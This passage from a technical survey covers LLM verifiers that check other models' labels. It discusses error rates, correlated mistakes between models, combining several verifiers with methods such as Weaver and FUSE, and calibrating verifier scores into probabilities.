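The relationship between solving and verifying was most clearly linear on problems of medium difficulty, where the correlation was above 0.9. On hard math problems, balanced accuracy stopped rising at about 65%, however good the verifier was. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points. A model that can answer every question in a task may still be poor at spotting another model's subtle mistakes, so accuracy on the task isn't enough to choose a verifier.

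Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and weaker verifier. The gap in verifier gain narrowed in three situations:

- On very easy problems, both verifiers accepted nearly all the correct answers, and there were few errors to remove.
- On very hard problems, neither verifier could judge the answers well.
- With strong labelers, both verifiers missed most of the errors.

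In all three cases, the gain was at most about 10 percentage points with either verifier, and often less. The weak verifier matched the strong one mostly because neither helped much. On the logic and reading problems, Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of the strongest labeler's wrong answers than GPT-4o did, but both rejected fewer than half.

This makes it easy to find out whether a stronger verifier is worth paying for. Zhou and colleagues measured both verifiers' balanced accuracy on half of the problems, then compared final accuracy on the other half. On the hardest problems, the verifiers' balanced accuracy was similar, and switching to GPT-4o barely improved final accuracy. On somewhat easier problems, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was clearly higher, and using it raised final accuracy substantially.

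In the AIME experiment described earlier, a stronger outside verifier helped and a weaker one hurt. Jain concludes that an outside verifier helps only when it is at least as capable as the labeler, but differences of two or three problems are weak evidence for such a strong claim.

There is better evidence that models choose poorly among their own attempts. GPT-5.4 mini got 36% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given when it chose among its eight attempts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash got 43%. The better solver of the two left more correct answers unused, and majority voting didn't recover them.

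### Frontier labelers with smaller verifiers

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested much newer models. The labeler answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five short claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the claim it finds weakest. If challenged, the labeler has to defend that claim. An answer counts as trusted only if the verifier accepts it and the labeler never changed it.

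The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a harder set of expert questions from many fields. The TPR and TNR below are calculated from the published coverage and accuracy, with every untrusted answer counted as rejected.

| Labeler and verifier | Questions | Base rate | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
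| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 77% | 77% | 84% | 84% | 48% |
| Same pair, verifier must challenge first | GPQA | 80% | 65% | 90% | 73% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini | GPQA | 78% | 43% | 98% | 54% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 20% | 31% | 15% | 23% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | HLE | 40% | 67% | 41% | 69% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 46% | 52% | 59% | 67% | 61% |

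On GPQA, the smaller verifiers were useful. GPT-5.4 mini accepted only about two of GPT-5.4's 44 wrong answers, but it also rejected nearly half of the correct ones. Haiku was more lenient, but a prompt requiring it to raise at least one challenge before accepting an answer increased its TNR, the share of wrong answers it rejected, from 48% to 67%. A low TNR can therefore partly reflect the prompt, not just the model's ability.

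Haiku also checked Sonnet's answers better than Sonnet did when checking itself in a single call. When both checks had to include at least one challenge, Haiku accepted 73% of the correct answers (TPR) and rejected 67% of the wrong ones (TNR), compared with about 67% and 52% for Sonnet. The rejection rates are based on only about 40 wrong answers per check.

On HLE, Haiku accepted 23% of Sonnet's correct answers (TPR) and 33% of its wrong ones (1 − TNR), so accuracy fell from 20% before checking to 15% among the accepted answers. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenges answers it vaguely recognizes and accepts those it can't evaluate at all. The drop in accuracy could still be partly due to chance. If this pair answered 513 questions, as the strongest pair did, the difference in accuracy between accepted and other answers is only about twice its standard error.

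Sedoc and colleagues argue that a small verifier can catch a faulty step without expert knowledge, by asking how one claim follows from another, but needs to know the subject to catch a false belief. This is plausible and fits the evidence on surface errors, but their own evidence for it is thin. They cite the gap in accuracy between the answers GPT-5.4 mini accepted and those it rejected, which was 46 points in chemistry but only 10 in physics. But GPT-5.4 got only about four physics questions wrong, and GPT-5.4 mini rejected about three of them. The physics gap was small because, with so few errors to find, most of the rejected answers were correct.

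Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 94% of the questions correctly, and this high base rate also complicates a comparison between two verifiers of its answers. Sedoc and colleagues describe the small Flash-Lite model as rejecting right and wrong answers at about the same rate, but their figures imply that it rejected about 41% of the right answers and 8 of the 11 wrong ones. GPT-5.5 Pro was no better at catching errors, rejecting 10 of 14 wrong answers, but it rejected only about 21% of the right ones. Some of that advantage may come from the procedure, because the labeler had up to six attempts to convince GPT-5.5 Pro and only one to convince Flash-Lite.

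### Checking proofs

Mathematical proofs are a harder test because a correct conclusion doesn't make the argument valid. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 888 proofs written by models, then had 11 models judge the same proofs. The table shows four of these verifiers, along with how often their own proofs of undergraduate problems were valid.

| Verifier | Own proofs valid | TPR | TNR |
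|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 65% | 79% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 96% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54% | 78% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21% | 95% | 39% |

On a set of harder problems, models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78 when rejections counted only if the verifier gave a sound reason. Proof-writing ability had a correlation of only 0.21 with a combined score for TPR and TNR, because some good provers were too strict. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all over conventional omissions or other details that the experts considered harmless.

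Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest exception. It was the second-best prover of undergraduate problems but accepted invalid proofs about as often as gpt-oss-120b, so leniency evidently doesn't depend only on ability. The absolute numbers are probably worse than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a verifier gave inconsistent verdicts.

Training again made a large difference. Kong and colleagues took Intern-S2-Preview, a 35-billion-parameter model that could prove only 27% of the undergraduate problems, and trained it on about 2,000 proofs with expert comments and 1,200 repaired ones. On 94 held-out proofs, its TNR rose from 52% to 77% and its TPR from 76% to 81%. When a proof had to pass eight separate checks, TNR was 85% and TPR was 79%. GPT-5.5 had a TNR of 80% and a TPR of 63% on the same proofs. The training data may well have included other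 proofs of the same problems, so the advantage could be smaller on new problems.

Better prompts can achieve some of this without training. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on proofs of olympiad problems. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all of the gap came from accepting flawed proofs, which the open models did 13.3 percentage points more often.

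The open models often repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it, or filled in a missing step without reporting the gap. One successful prompt made use of this gap-filling by asking the verifier to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. The final system ran each proof through 12 prompts, some of them repeats, and accepted it if at least eight verdicts were favorable. This raised the open models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and brought Qwen3.5-35B close to the frontier models.

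These results conflict less with the drop to 17% than they seem to, because the verifiers were newer than the proofs, which came from datasets published in 2025. A small model from 2026 is cheaper than GPT-5.2, but it may not be weaker than the models that wrote the proofs.

### Measuring the verifier on the labeler's own errors

A verifier's true negative rate (TNR) measured on one labeler's mistakes can greatly overstate how well it catches another's. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper, therefore argues that an operator should measure how often a verifier accepts errors by testing it on the actual labeler's errors, not on invented ones or those of other models. An operator who switches to a better labeler needs to measure again.

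Measuring a verifier's true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong labels it rejects, takes more human checking when the labeler is stronger, because fewer of its labels are wrong. If 95% of labels are correct, people have to check 1,000 labels to find about 50 errors. If the verifier rejects 25 of those errors, its TNR is 50%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

An operator can estimate the labeler's accuracy by having the verifier judge many labels and using a smaller hand-checked sample to correct for the verifier's biases. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, a 2025 theory paper, proves that when the verifier is no more accurate than the labeler, no such correction can reduce the number of hand-checked labels needed by more than half. An operator who would otherwise need 1,000 still needs at least 500.

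## Shared mistakes and the use of several verifiers

A verifier tends to accept mistakes that it would have made, so the more mistakes it shares with the labeler, the fewer errors it catches. Mistakes that verifiers share with one another also limit how much an operator gains from adding more verifiers.

### How a shared mistake passes the check

Suppose each question has four choices. The verifier answers the question itself and accepts the label only if the two answers match. It is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the labeler is right. A wrong label passes only if the verifier picks the same wrong choice. If the verifier's wrong answers are spread randomly over the three wrong choices, this happens 20% × 1/3 of the time, or for about 7 of every 100 wrong labels.

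Now suppose the verifier errs on half of the questions that the labeler gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the labeler in 60% of those cases. Then 30 of every 100 wrong labels pass (50% × 60%). Missing the same questions more often would by itself raise the number from 7 to 17, and giving the same wrong answers more often would by itself raise it to 12.

The verifier need not be any less accurate for this to happen. The table takes 1,000 labels, 900 of them correct.

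| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Correct labels accepted | 720 | 750 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 7 | 30 |
| Accuracy of accepted labels | 99.1% | 96.2% |

An operator comparing the two verifiers on a benchmark would see no difference, although one lets through more than four times as many errors.

### How often models make the same mistake

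The figure of 60% is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-choice questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% at random.

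Models make the same mistakes partly because some wrong choices are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key may also inflate the figures for shared errors, since two models that both give the true answer are then counted as sharing an error. This would affect accurate models most, because they make few real errors.

More accurate models shared more of their errors. On HELM, when either model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, the pair's agreement on wrong answers was about 5 points higher. Coming from the same company added only 2 points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where a shared architecture added another 8. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

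Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that they call CAPA. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong choices. For the labeler and verifier in the table, it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 / 3, or 0.727. With shared errors, the two agree on 780 of the 1,000 questions, so CAPA is (0.78 − 0.727) / (1 − 0.727), or 0.20. With independent errors, CAPA is 0. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to each choice, so two models split 51 to 49 in opposite directions count as nearly alike.

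Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models, the more alike their mistakes were. Mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

It is less clear how much an operator gains by choosing a verifier from another family. *Beyond Self-Checking* (2026) reports correlations of 0.54 across families and 0.77 within them for nine frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a much smaller difference when nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39 across families and 0.44 within them. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different families, and the highest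 correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Kohli's panel included only two same-family pairs, so its within-family average is rough. The larger figures come from a system that scores answers with token probabilities, and if they are correlations between those scores, they aren't comparable with correlations between errors. Neither result justifies assuming that two models are independent because they have different brand names.

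### Self-verification, same-family and cross-family checks

*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, from late 2025, is the broadest test of how the relationship between labeler and verifier affects the result. It covers 37 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Sixteen are base models, trained to predict text without further training to follow instructions or reason. The nine benchmarks cover grade-school and competition math, common sense, graduate-level science, two parts of MMLU, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, and 3SAT, a puzzle about making a logical formula true. Each verifier reasoned about an answer and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

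The researchers compared pairs by verifier gain, the improvement over the base rate b. In terms of the verifier's TPR and TNR,

verifier gain = b × (1 − b) × (TPR + TNR − 1) / coverage.

The gain cannot exceed 1 − b, the labeler's error rate. In the four-choice example, the gain is 9.1 points with independent errors and 6.2 with shared errors.

An operator who sets rejected labels aside gets exactly this improvement on the labels that remain. The researchers instead intended the labeler to try again until the verifier accepts an answer. They tested this on 144 pairs, with up to ten attempts per question. The measured improvement followed verifier gain more closely as the number of attempts rose.

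Verifier gain can still overstate what retrying achieves. Suppose half the questions are easy: the labeler gets them all right, and the verifier accepts every answer. On the other half, the labeler is right 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts 50% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. About 92% of accepted answers are right, mostly because most of them come from the easy questions. If the labeler retries every question until the verifier accepts an answer, only about 68% of the final answers are right.

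Models gained least from verifying their own answers, slightly more when the verifier was another model from the same family, and most when it came from a different family. Models that were better at the tasks did not gain more from checking themselves. More accurate verifiers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly fewer from models in other families.

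The researchers suggest that the stronger models had already checked their work while answering, which would leave little for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Kim, in *SIEVE* (2026), found a similar pattern in newer small models. A simple self-check did not improve the results of any of the six Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models tested, which had 2 to 31 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems.

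The averages probably overstate the benefit of using a verifier from a different family than the labeler. In self-verification, a strong verifier always checks a strong labeler, whose errors are few and subtle. The cross-family average for the same verifier covers a wide range of labelers, many of them small. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker labelers' errors are easier to catch, so gains would be larger across families even if family made no difference. For the same reason, the averages are poor evidence of how well a weak verifier can check a strong labeler from another company.

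The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so some of the "cross-family" pairs consist of related models. The results would therefore tend to understate any real benefit of using unrelated models.

A more direct test used embeddings to measure how alike the models' solutions were. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar content have embeddings that are close together. For 12 of the smaller models, the researchers compared the embeddings of each pair's solutions to the same problems. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more alike. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. A second measure, the probability that the verifier gave to the labeler's text, showed the same pattern.

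Accuracy might also explain part of this, since two accurate models often write similar correct solutions, and an accurate labeler leaves less room for gain. Goel and colleagues did control for accuracy. They had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers, and measured similarity on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even among models of equal accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

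The link between similarity and higher marks was stronger in small judges. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation was 0.60 to 0.65 for the five judges with at most 27 billion parameters, and 0.35 to 0.45 for the four larger ones. An operator with a small verifier therefore has more reason to worry about how closely it resembles the labeler. Goel and colleagues say they have not shown that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar without also making it less capable.

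In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, post-training made the gains from verification depend more on whose answers a model checked. It raised task accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 models and 35.4% for Qwen3 models. But models in both families also accepted more of their own wrong answers, and the gains from checking their own work fell. The gains from checking other families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

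Verification gave larger gains on math problems, Sudoku and 3SAT than on knowledge questions, where the verifier needs to know much the same facts as the labeler. Gains were also small on matrix multiplication, so having a precise right answer isn't enough to make a task easy to check. Most labeling is probably closer to the knowledge questions.

Even a strong verifier from another developer can fail in one subject while working in others. The results of Sedoc and colleagues imply that when Gemini 3.1 Pro checked GPT-5.5's answers to HLE, it accepted 14 of 35 wrong answers in mathematics but 11 of 15 in engineering. Of the engineering answers it accepted, 31% were right, compared with 56% of those it rejected. With only 25 engineering questions, this could be chance, but an operator whose labels cover several subjects should test the verifier in each one.

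### When similarity helps

Similarity to the stronger model seems to make a model a better source of surrogate confidence, although it makes a verifier worse. Llama 2 70B was a better surrogate for GPT-4 than the 13B version was, and the questions it answered correctly also overlapped more with those GPT-4 answered correctly. These results don't explain why similarity would have opposite effects in the two uses.

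A surrogate model estimates how hard a question is, so it should do poorly on the same questions as the labeler. A verifier, however, has to reject a particular wrong answer, and it can't do that if it makes the same mistake as the labeler.

The two verifiers from the four-choice example show both effects. Suppose each has low confidence on exactly the questions it gets wrong. The operator can send a label to review either when the verifier has low confidence or when its answer differs from the label.

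| Wrong labels sent to review, out of 100 | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Because the verifier is unsure | 20 | 50 |
| Because its answer differs | 93 | 70 |

With independent errors, the verifier has low confidence on 20% of both the wrong and the correct labels, so its confidence doesn't help find the wrong ones. With shared errors, it has low confidence on half of the wrong labels and only 17% of the correct ones. Sharing errors therefore makes low confidence a better sign of a wrong label, but makes comparing answers less effective. Comparing answers still catches more errors in both columns, but the example is idealized, and a real verifier's confidence doesn't identify its own errors so precisely.

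The most useful second model would have difficulty with the same questions as the labeler but give different wrong answers. If the verifier erred on half of the labeler's wrong items but chose among the wrong answers at random, its low confidence would still catch 50 of the 100 errors, and comparing answers would catch 83 instead of 70. An operator can look for such a model by taking a sample of labels already marked right or wrong and counting, among the wrong ones, how often the verifier's own answer is also wrong and how often it is the same wrong answer.

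Gorbett and Jana's results fit this explanation. On MMLU, perplexity worked better than entropy, which ignores the letter the labeler chose. On math problems, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.66 when computed over the labeler's whole solution and 0.62 when computed over the final number alone. Much of the useful information apparently came from the verifier's disagreement with the labeler's particular answer.

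### Combining several weak verifiers

If one verifier misses too many errors, an operator can add others and combine their votes. A simple majority vote counts good and poor verifiers equally. Weighting the votes by quality normally requires some labels already marked correct or incorrect. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that instead estimates each verifier's quality mostly from how often the verifiers agree. "Weak" in the title means error-prone, not necessarily less accurate than the labeler.

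Some of Weaver's verifiers are language models that judge whether an answer is correct, and others are reward models, which are trained to rate answers with a number. Weaver puts all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and turns each one into a vote to accept or reject. It also drops verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing, when their acceptance rate doesn't fit the share of answers that are correct.

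It then assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Under that assumption, for verifiers i and j,

share of labels both accept = b × TPR_i × TPR_j + (1 − b) × (1 − TNR_i) × (1 − TNR_j).

Suppose b is 0.6, and three verifiers each have a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.7. Each accepts 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60% of labels. If their votes had nothing to do with the truth, any two would both accept 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Under the formula they both accept 42%. The extra 6 points arise because both verifiers are responding to whether the label is right:

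extra agreement = b × (1 − b) × (TPR_i + TNR_i − 1) × (TPR_j + TNR_j − 1).

An operator who knows b can calculate each verifier's TPR and TNR without anyone marking individual labels. Dividing 0.06 by 0.6 × 0.4 gives 0.25, and the square root of that, 0.5, is TPR + TNR − 1 for each of the three verifiers. Combined with the acceptance rate of 60%, this gives a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.7. If the verifiers differ in quality, the three pairs provide three equations for the three unknown values. With more verifiers there are more equations than unknowns, and Weaver computes the values that best fit all of them.

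The method still needs a few marked questions to estimate b and to set the thresholds that turn scores into votes. It also needs most of the verifiers to be better than chance, because −0.5 fits the agreement in the example as well as 0.5 does, and −0.5 would mean that all three verifiers are worse than chance.

With the estimates in hand, Weaver calculates the probability that a label is correct by Bayes' rule:

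P(correct | votes) = b × A / (b × A + (1 − b) × W).

A is the probability of the observed votes if the label is correct. It is the product of one factor per verifier, which is TPR for an accept and 1 − TPR for a reject. W is the corresponding probability if the label is wrong, with factors of 1 − TNR for an accept and TNR for a reject.

If all three verifiers accept, b × A is 0.6 × 0.8³, or 0.3072, and (1 − b) × W is 0.4 × 0.3³, or 0.0108. The probability that the label is correct is then 0.3072 / (0.3072 + 0.0108), or 0.97. If one accepts and two reject, b × A is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.0192, and (1 − b) × W is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.0588, so the probability is 0.25.

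| Votes | Share of labels | Probability that the label is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three accept | 32% | 0.97 |
| Two accept, one rejects | 31% | 0.75 |
| One accepts, two reject | 23% | 0.25 |
| Three reject | 14% | 0.03 |

Under the formula, a label can be more likely right than wrong even when most verifiers reject it. For example, if the one verifier that accepts the label has a TPR and TNR of 0.9, and the two that reject it have the original values, the label has a 0.52 probability of being right.

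### Weaver's results

Saad-Falcon and colleagues used Weaver, with 33 verifiers of up to 72 billion parameters, to choose among 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave to each question. Weaver's choices averaged 87.7% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for the first answer and 72.2% for the most common one. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, reached 86.7% with one answer per question. When the labeler was Llama 3.1 8B and the verifiers had at most about 8 billion parameters, Weaver's choices were 70.0% accurate, compared with 57.2% for the most common answer.

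One of Weaver's four scores was probably wrong. For *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) reran Weaver's published code and data and got 64.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 72.1% in the original paper. They describe the differences as typos in the original tables. With the corrected score, Weaver's average is about 85.7%, slightly below o3-mini's but still well above the average from choosing the most common answer.

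In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the steps before the voting raised accuracy. Dropping verifiers with extreme acceptance rates raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. Using marked questions to set the vote thresholds, instead of fixing them at 0.5, raised it from 79.0% to 84.5% with 1% of the questions marked and to 87.5% with 5%.

Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single verifier with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probabilities. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the compute for verification by 99.97%, or by about 97% when the compute for writing the 100 answers is included. They trained it on 80% of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, so an operator would probably need to train a new one for each kind of task. The small verifier can also learn any mistakes that the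 33 verifiers share.

### When the verifiers share mistakes

Weaver's formula multiplies the votes together as if each were independent evidence. If the three verifiers in the example were copies of one model, they would always vote alike, and three accepts would carry no more information than one. The probability that the label is correct would then be 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12), or 0.80, but the formula would still give 0.97.

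The quality estimates are also wrong. Any two copies both accept 60% of labels instead of 42%, so the extra agreement is 0.24 instead of 0.06. Dividing by 0.6 × 0.4 gives 1, which means a TPR and TNR of 100%. Weaver would rate three copies of a mediocre verifier as perfect, because it can't distinguish agreement on the truth from shared mistakes.

Real verifiers aren't copies, but they are far from independent. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

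effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of verifiers and r the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. However many models with this correlation an operator adds, the total stays below 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Kohli's test is close to ordinary labeling. The nine models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, gave each of 1,000 sentence pairs one of three labels. The majority label from 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine models agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous labels were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the share would have been about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason first made their errors more correlated.

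Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because the dataset includes many items that people disagree about. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Better ways of counting the votes hardly helped, and the reliable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent votes would have achieved. But an operator needs marked labels to find out which model is best, so the panel may still be the safer choice when there are none.

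Lee and colleagues designed FUSE to rely less on the assumption that verifiers are independent. If verifiers voted independently given whether a label is right or wrong, how often pairs of them agree would have a fixed relationship to how often groups of three do. FUSE measures how far the votes depart from this relationship and adjusts each verifier's threshold to reduce the departure. It uses no marked questions, but it did about as well as Weaver on Weaver's own data. It also beat the best single verifier in nine of ten comparisons, unlike Kohli's panel. Combining verifiers may have helped more here because Weaver's judges and reward models are more varied than Kohli's nine general-purpose models.

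Another test shows how much the results depend on the verifiers. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered each of 649 HLE questions 50 times, and seven models, including GPT-5.2, scored the answers. Lee and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini had answered correctly at least once, so perfect selection would have scored 100%. A random choice was right 52.1% of the time, Weaver's choice 51.2% and FUSE's 54.3%. The verifiers' scores were correlated even when correct and incorrect answers were considered separately, and four of the stronger models formed a cluster.

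In the other test, Qwen3-30B answered 123 problems based on proposals for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nine open models scored its answers. Most of these verifiers were only slightly better than chance, but their errors were nearly independent. Averaging their scores raised accuracy from 53.3% to 63.8%, while the best single verifier reached 59.7%. The nine poor verifiers, which erred separately, were more useful here than seven better ones had been on HLE, although the HLE questions may also have been harder to check.

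An operator should therefore measure how often the verifiers err together before using many of them. At the correlation that Kohli found, a second verifier raises the number of effective votes from 1 to 1.4. Going from five verifiers to nine raises it only from about 2.0 to 2.2 and takes 80% more computation if each verifier uses the same amount.

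## Turning verifier scores into calibrated probabilities

A score from one verifier or several can rank labels well without being a probability of correctness. A log-probability is never above zero, and a rating of 7 out of 10 doesn't mean that 70% of such labels are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that people who use language models as judges, or to generate data, commonly assume without checking that the models' confidence is calibrated. An operator can check calibration by having people mark a sample of labels right or wrong, and can use the same sample to fit a map from scores to probabilities. The map is easy to fit, but it may become inaccurate as soon as the labeler or the data changes.

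### Three ways to fit the map

Temperature scaling is the simplest method. It takes the log-odds of a score s, which are ln(s / (1 − s)), divides them by a single number T, and turns the result back into a probability:

p = σ(log-odds(s) / T), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A temperature above 1 pulls scores toward 0.5. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model checks answers against a reference answer, and a temperature of 1.75 made its scores almost perfectly calibrated. That temperature turns 0.90 into 0.78 and 0.99 into 0.93. But a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5, so temperature scaling can't correct a verifier that gives 0.8 to labels that are right 40% of the time.

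Platt scaling can, because it has a second number that moves all the scores up or down:

p = σ(a × log-odds(s) + c).

If the scores don't lie between 0 and 1, the operator can use them in the formula in place of the log-odds. With a = 0.6 and c = −3, a rating of 5 out of 10 becomes 0.50, a 7 becomes 0.77 and a 10 becomes 0.95. A program finds a and c by minimizing log loss on the hand-checked labels, which is the same loss used to train a discriminative verifier.

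If *a* is negative, high scores indicate wrong labels, and the map reverses the order of the scores. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows that a judge that picks the better of two answers 30% of the time is in theory as informative as one that does so 70% of the time, provided the operator knows how often the judge is right.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It starts from the share of right labels at each score and merges neighboring scores wherever that share falls as the score rises. For the ten invented labels used earlier, it gives this map:

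| Verifier's score | Labels | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | J | 0 |
| 0.35 to 0.55 | H, I | 0.5 |
| 0.60 to 0.92 | C to G | 0.8 |
| 0.95 and above | A, B | 1 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) on these ten labels is now zero. But the map also converts a score of 0.95 to a probability of 1, based on only two labels. An operator should therefore measure calibration on hand-checked labels that were not used to fit the map.

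Temperature scaling keeps labels in the same order, as does Platt scaling when a is positive, so AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression creates ties, which can erase useful distinctions. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three judge models rated diagnoses more strictly than an expert panel did. The paper used 330 expert ratings to fit a separate isotonic map for each judge and each of four scores. The maps brought the judges closer to agreement, but they also raised all the ratings, which then bunched together near the scale's maximum of 5.

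### How many hand-checked labels the map needs

An operator can skip these methods and measure accuracy in ten score bands. With 50 hand-checked labels per band, this takes 500 labels, and an accuracy of 80% in one band still has a margin of error of about 11 points. Platt scaling needs fewer labels because it uses all of them to fit two numbers. Isotonic regression needs more labels than Platt scaling but fewer than measuring each band. According to *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), it can correct distortions that don't fit Platt's curve, but its results vary more.

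Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether 16 marked answers are enough to recalibrate a verifier. Their verifiers stated a confidence between 0 and 1 in answers to eight kinds of task. A temperature fitted to 16 answers from the task at hand had a "harm rate" of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for a Platt map fitted to a different task. The harm rate is presumably the share of cases in which recalibration made the scores worse. Avoiding harm was easy here because the original scores were so poor. Their average Brier score was 0.414 for the eight main verifiers, and always answering 0.5 would have given a better score of 0.25. Sixteen labels may be enough to reduce a verifier's overconfidence, but they are too few to determine whether a score means 0.90 or 0.95.

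With several hundred labels, Platt scaling can still be the better choice. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* split 968 marked answers in half, fitted the calibration maps on one half and tested them on the other. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.111 to 0.060, while isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.088.

More labels don't help if the calibration curve has the wrong shape. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied Platt scaling to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's confidence in its own MMLU answers. ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.090 on held-out questions. It was 0.091 on the questions used for fitting, so the remaining error probably didn't come from fitting on too few questions.

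The number of wrong labels in the sample also matters. A random sample of 200 labels that are 95% right contains only about ten errors, and the low end of the map depends almost entirely on them. The operator can find more errors by checking extra labels with low scores. This doesn't bias the share of right labels at any given score, but it does bias the overall share, so the operator needs a separate random sample to estimate the base rate.

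A badly fitted map from scores to probabilities can make calibration worse. In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, a small language model, to predict whether larger models had answered questions correctly. For Llama 3.1 70B's answers to one set of questions, BERT's scores had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.058, compared with 0.308 for Llama's own probabilities. Platt scaling lowered Llama's ECE only to 0.236 and raised BERT's to 0.143. It also compressed the scores so much that over 91% of Llama's fell into a single bin out of ten.

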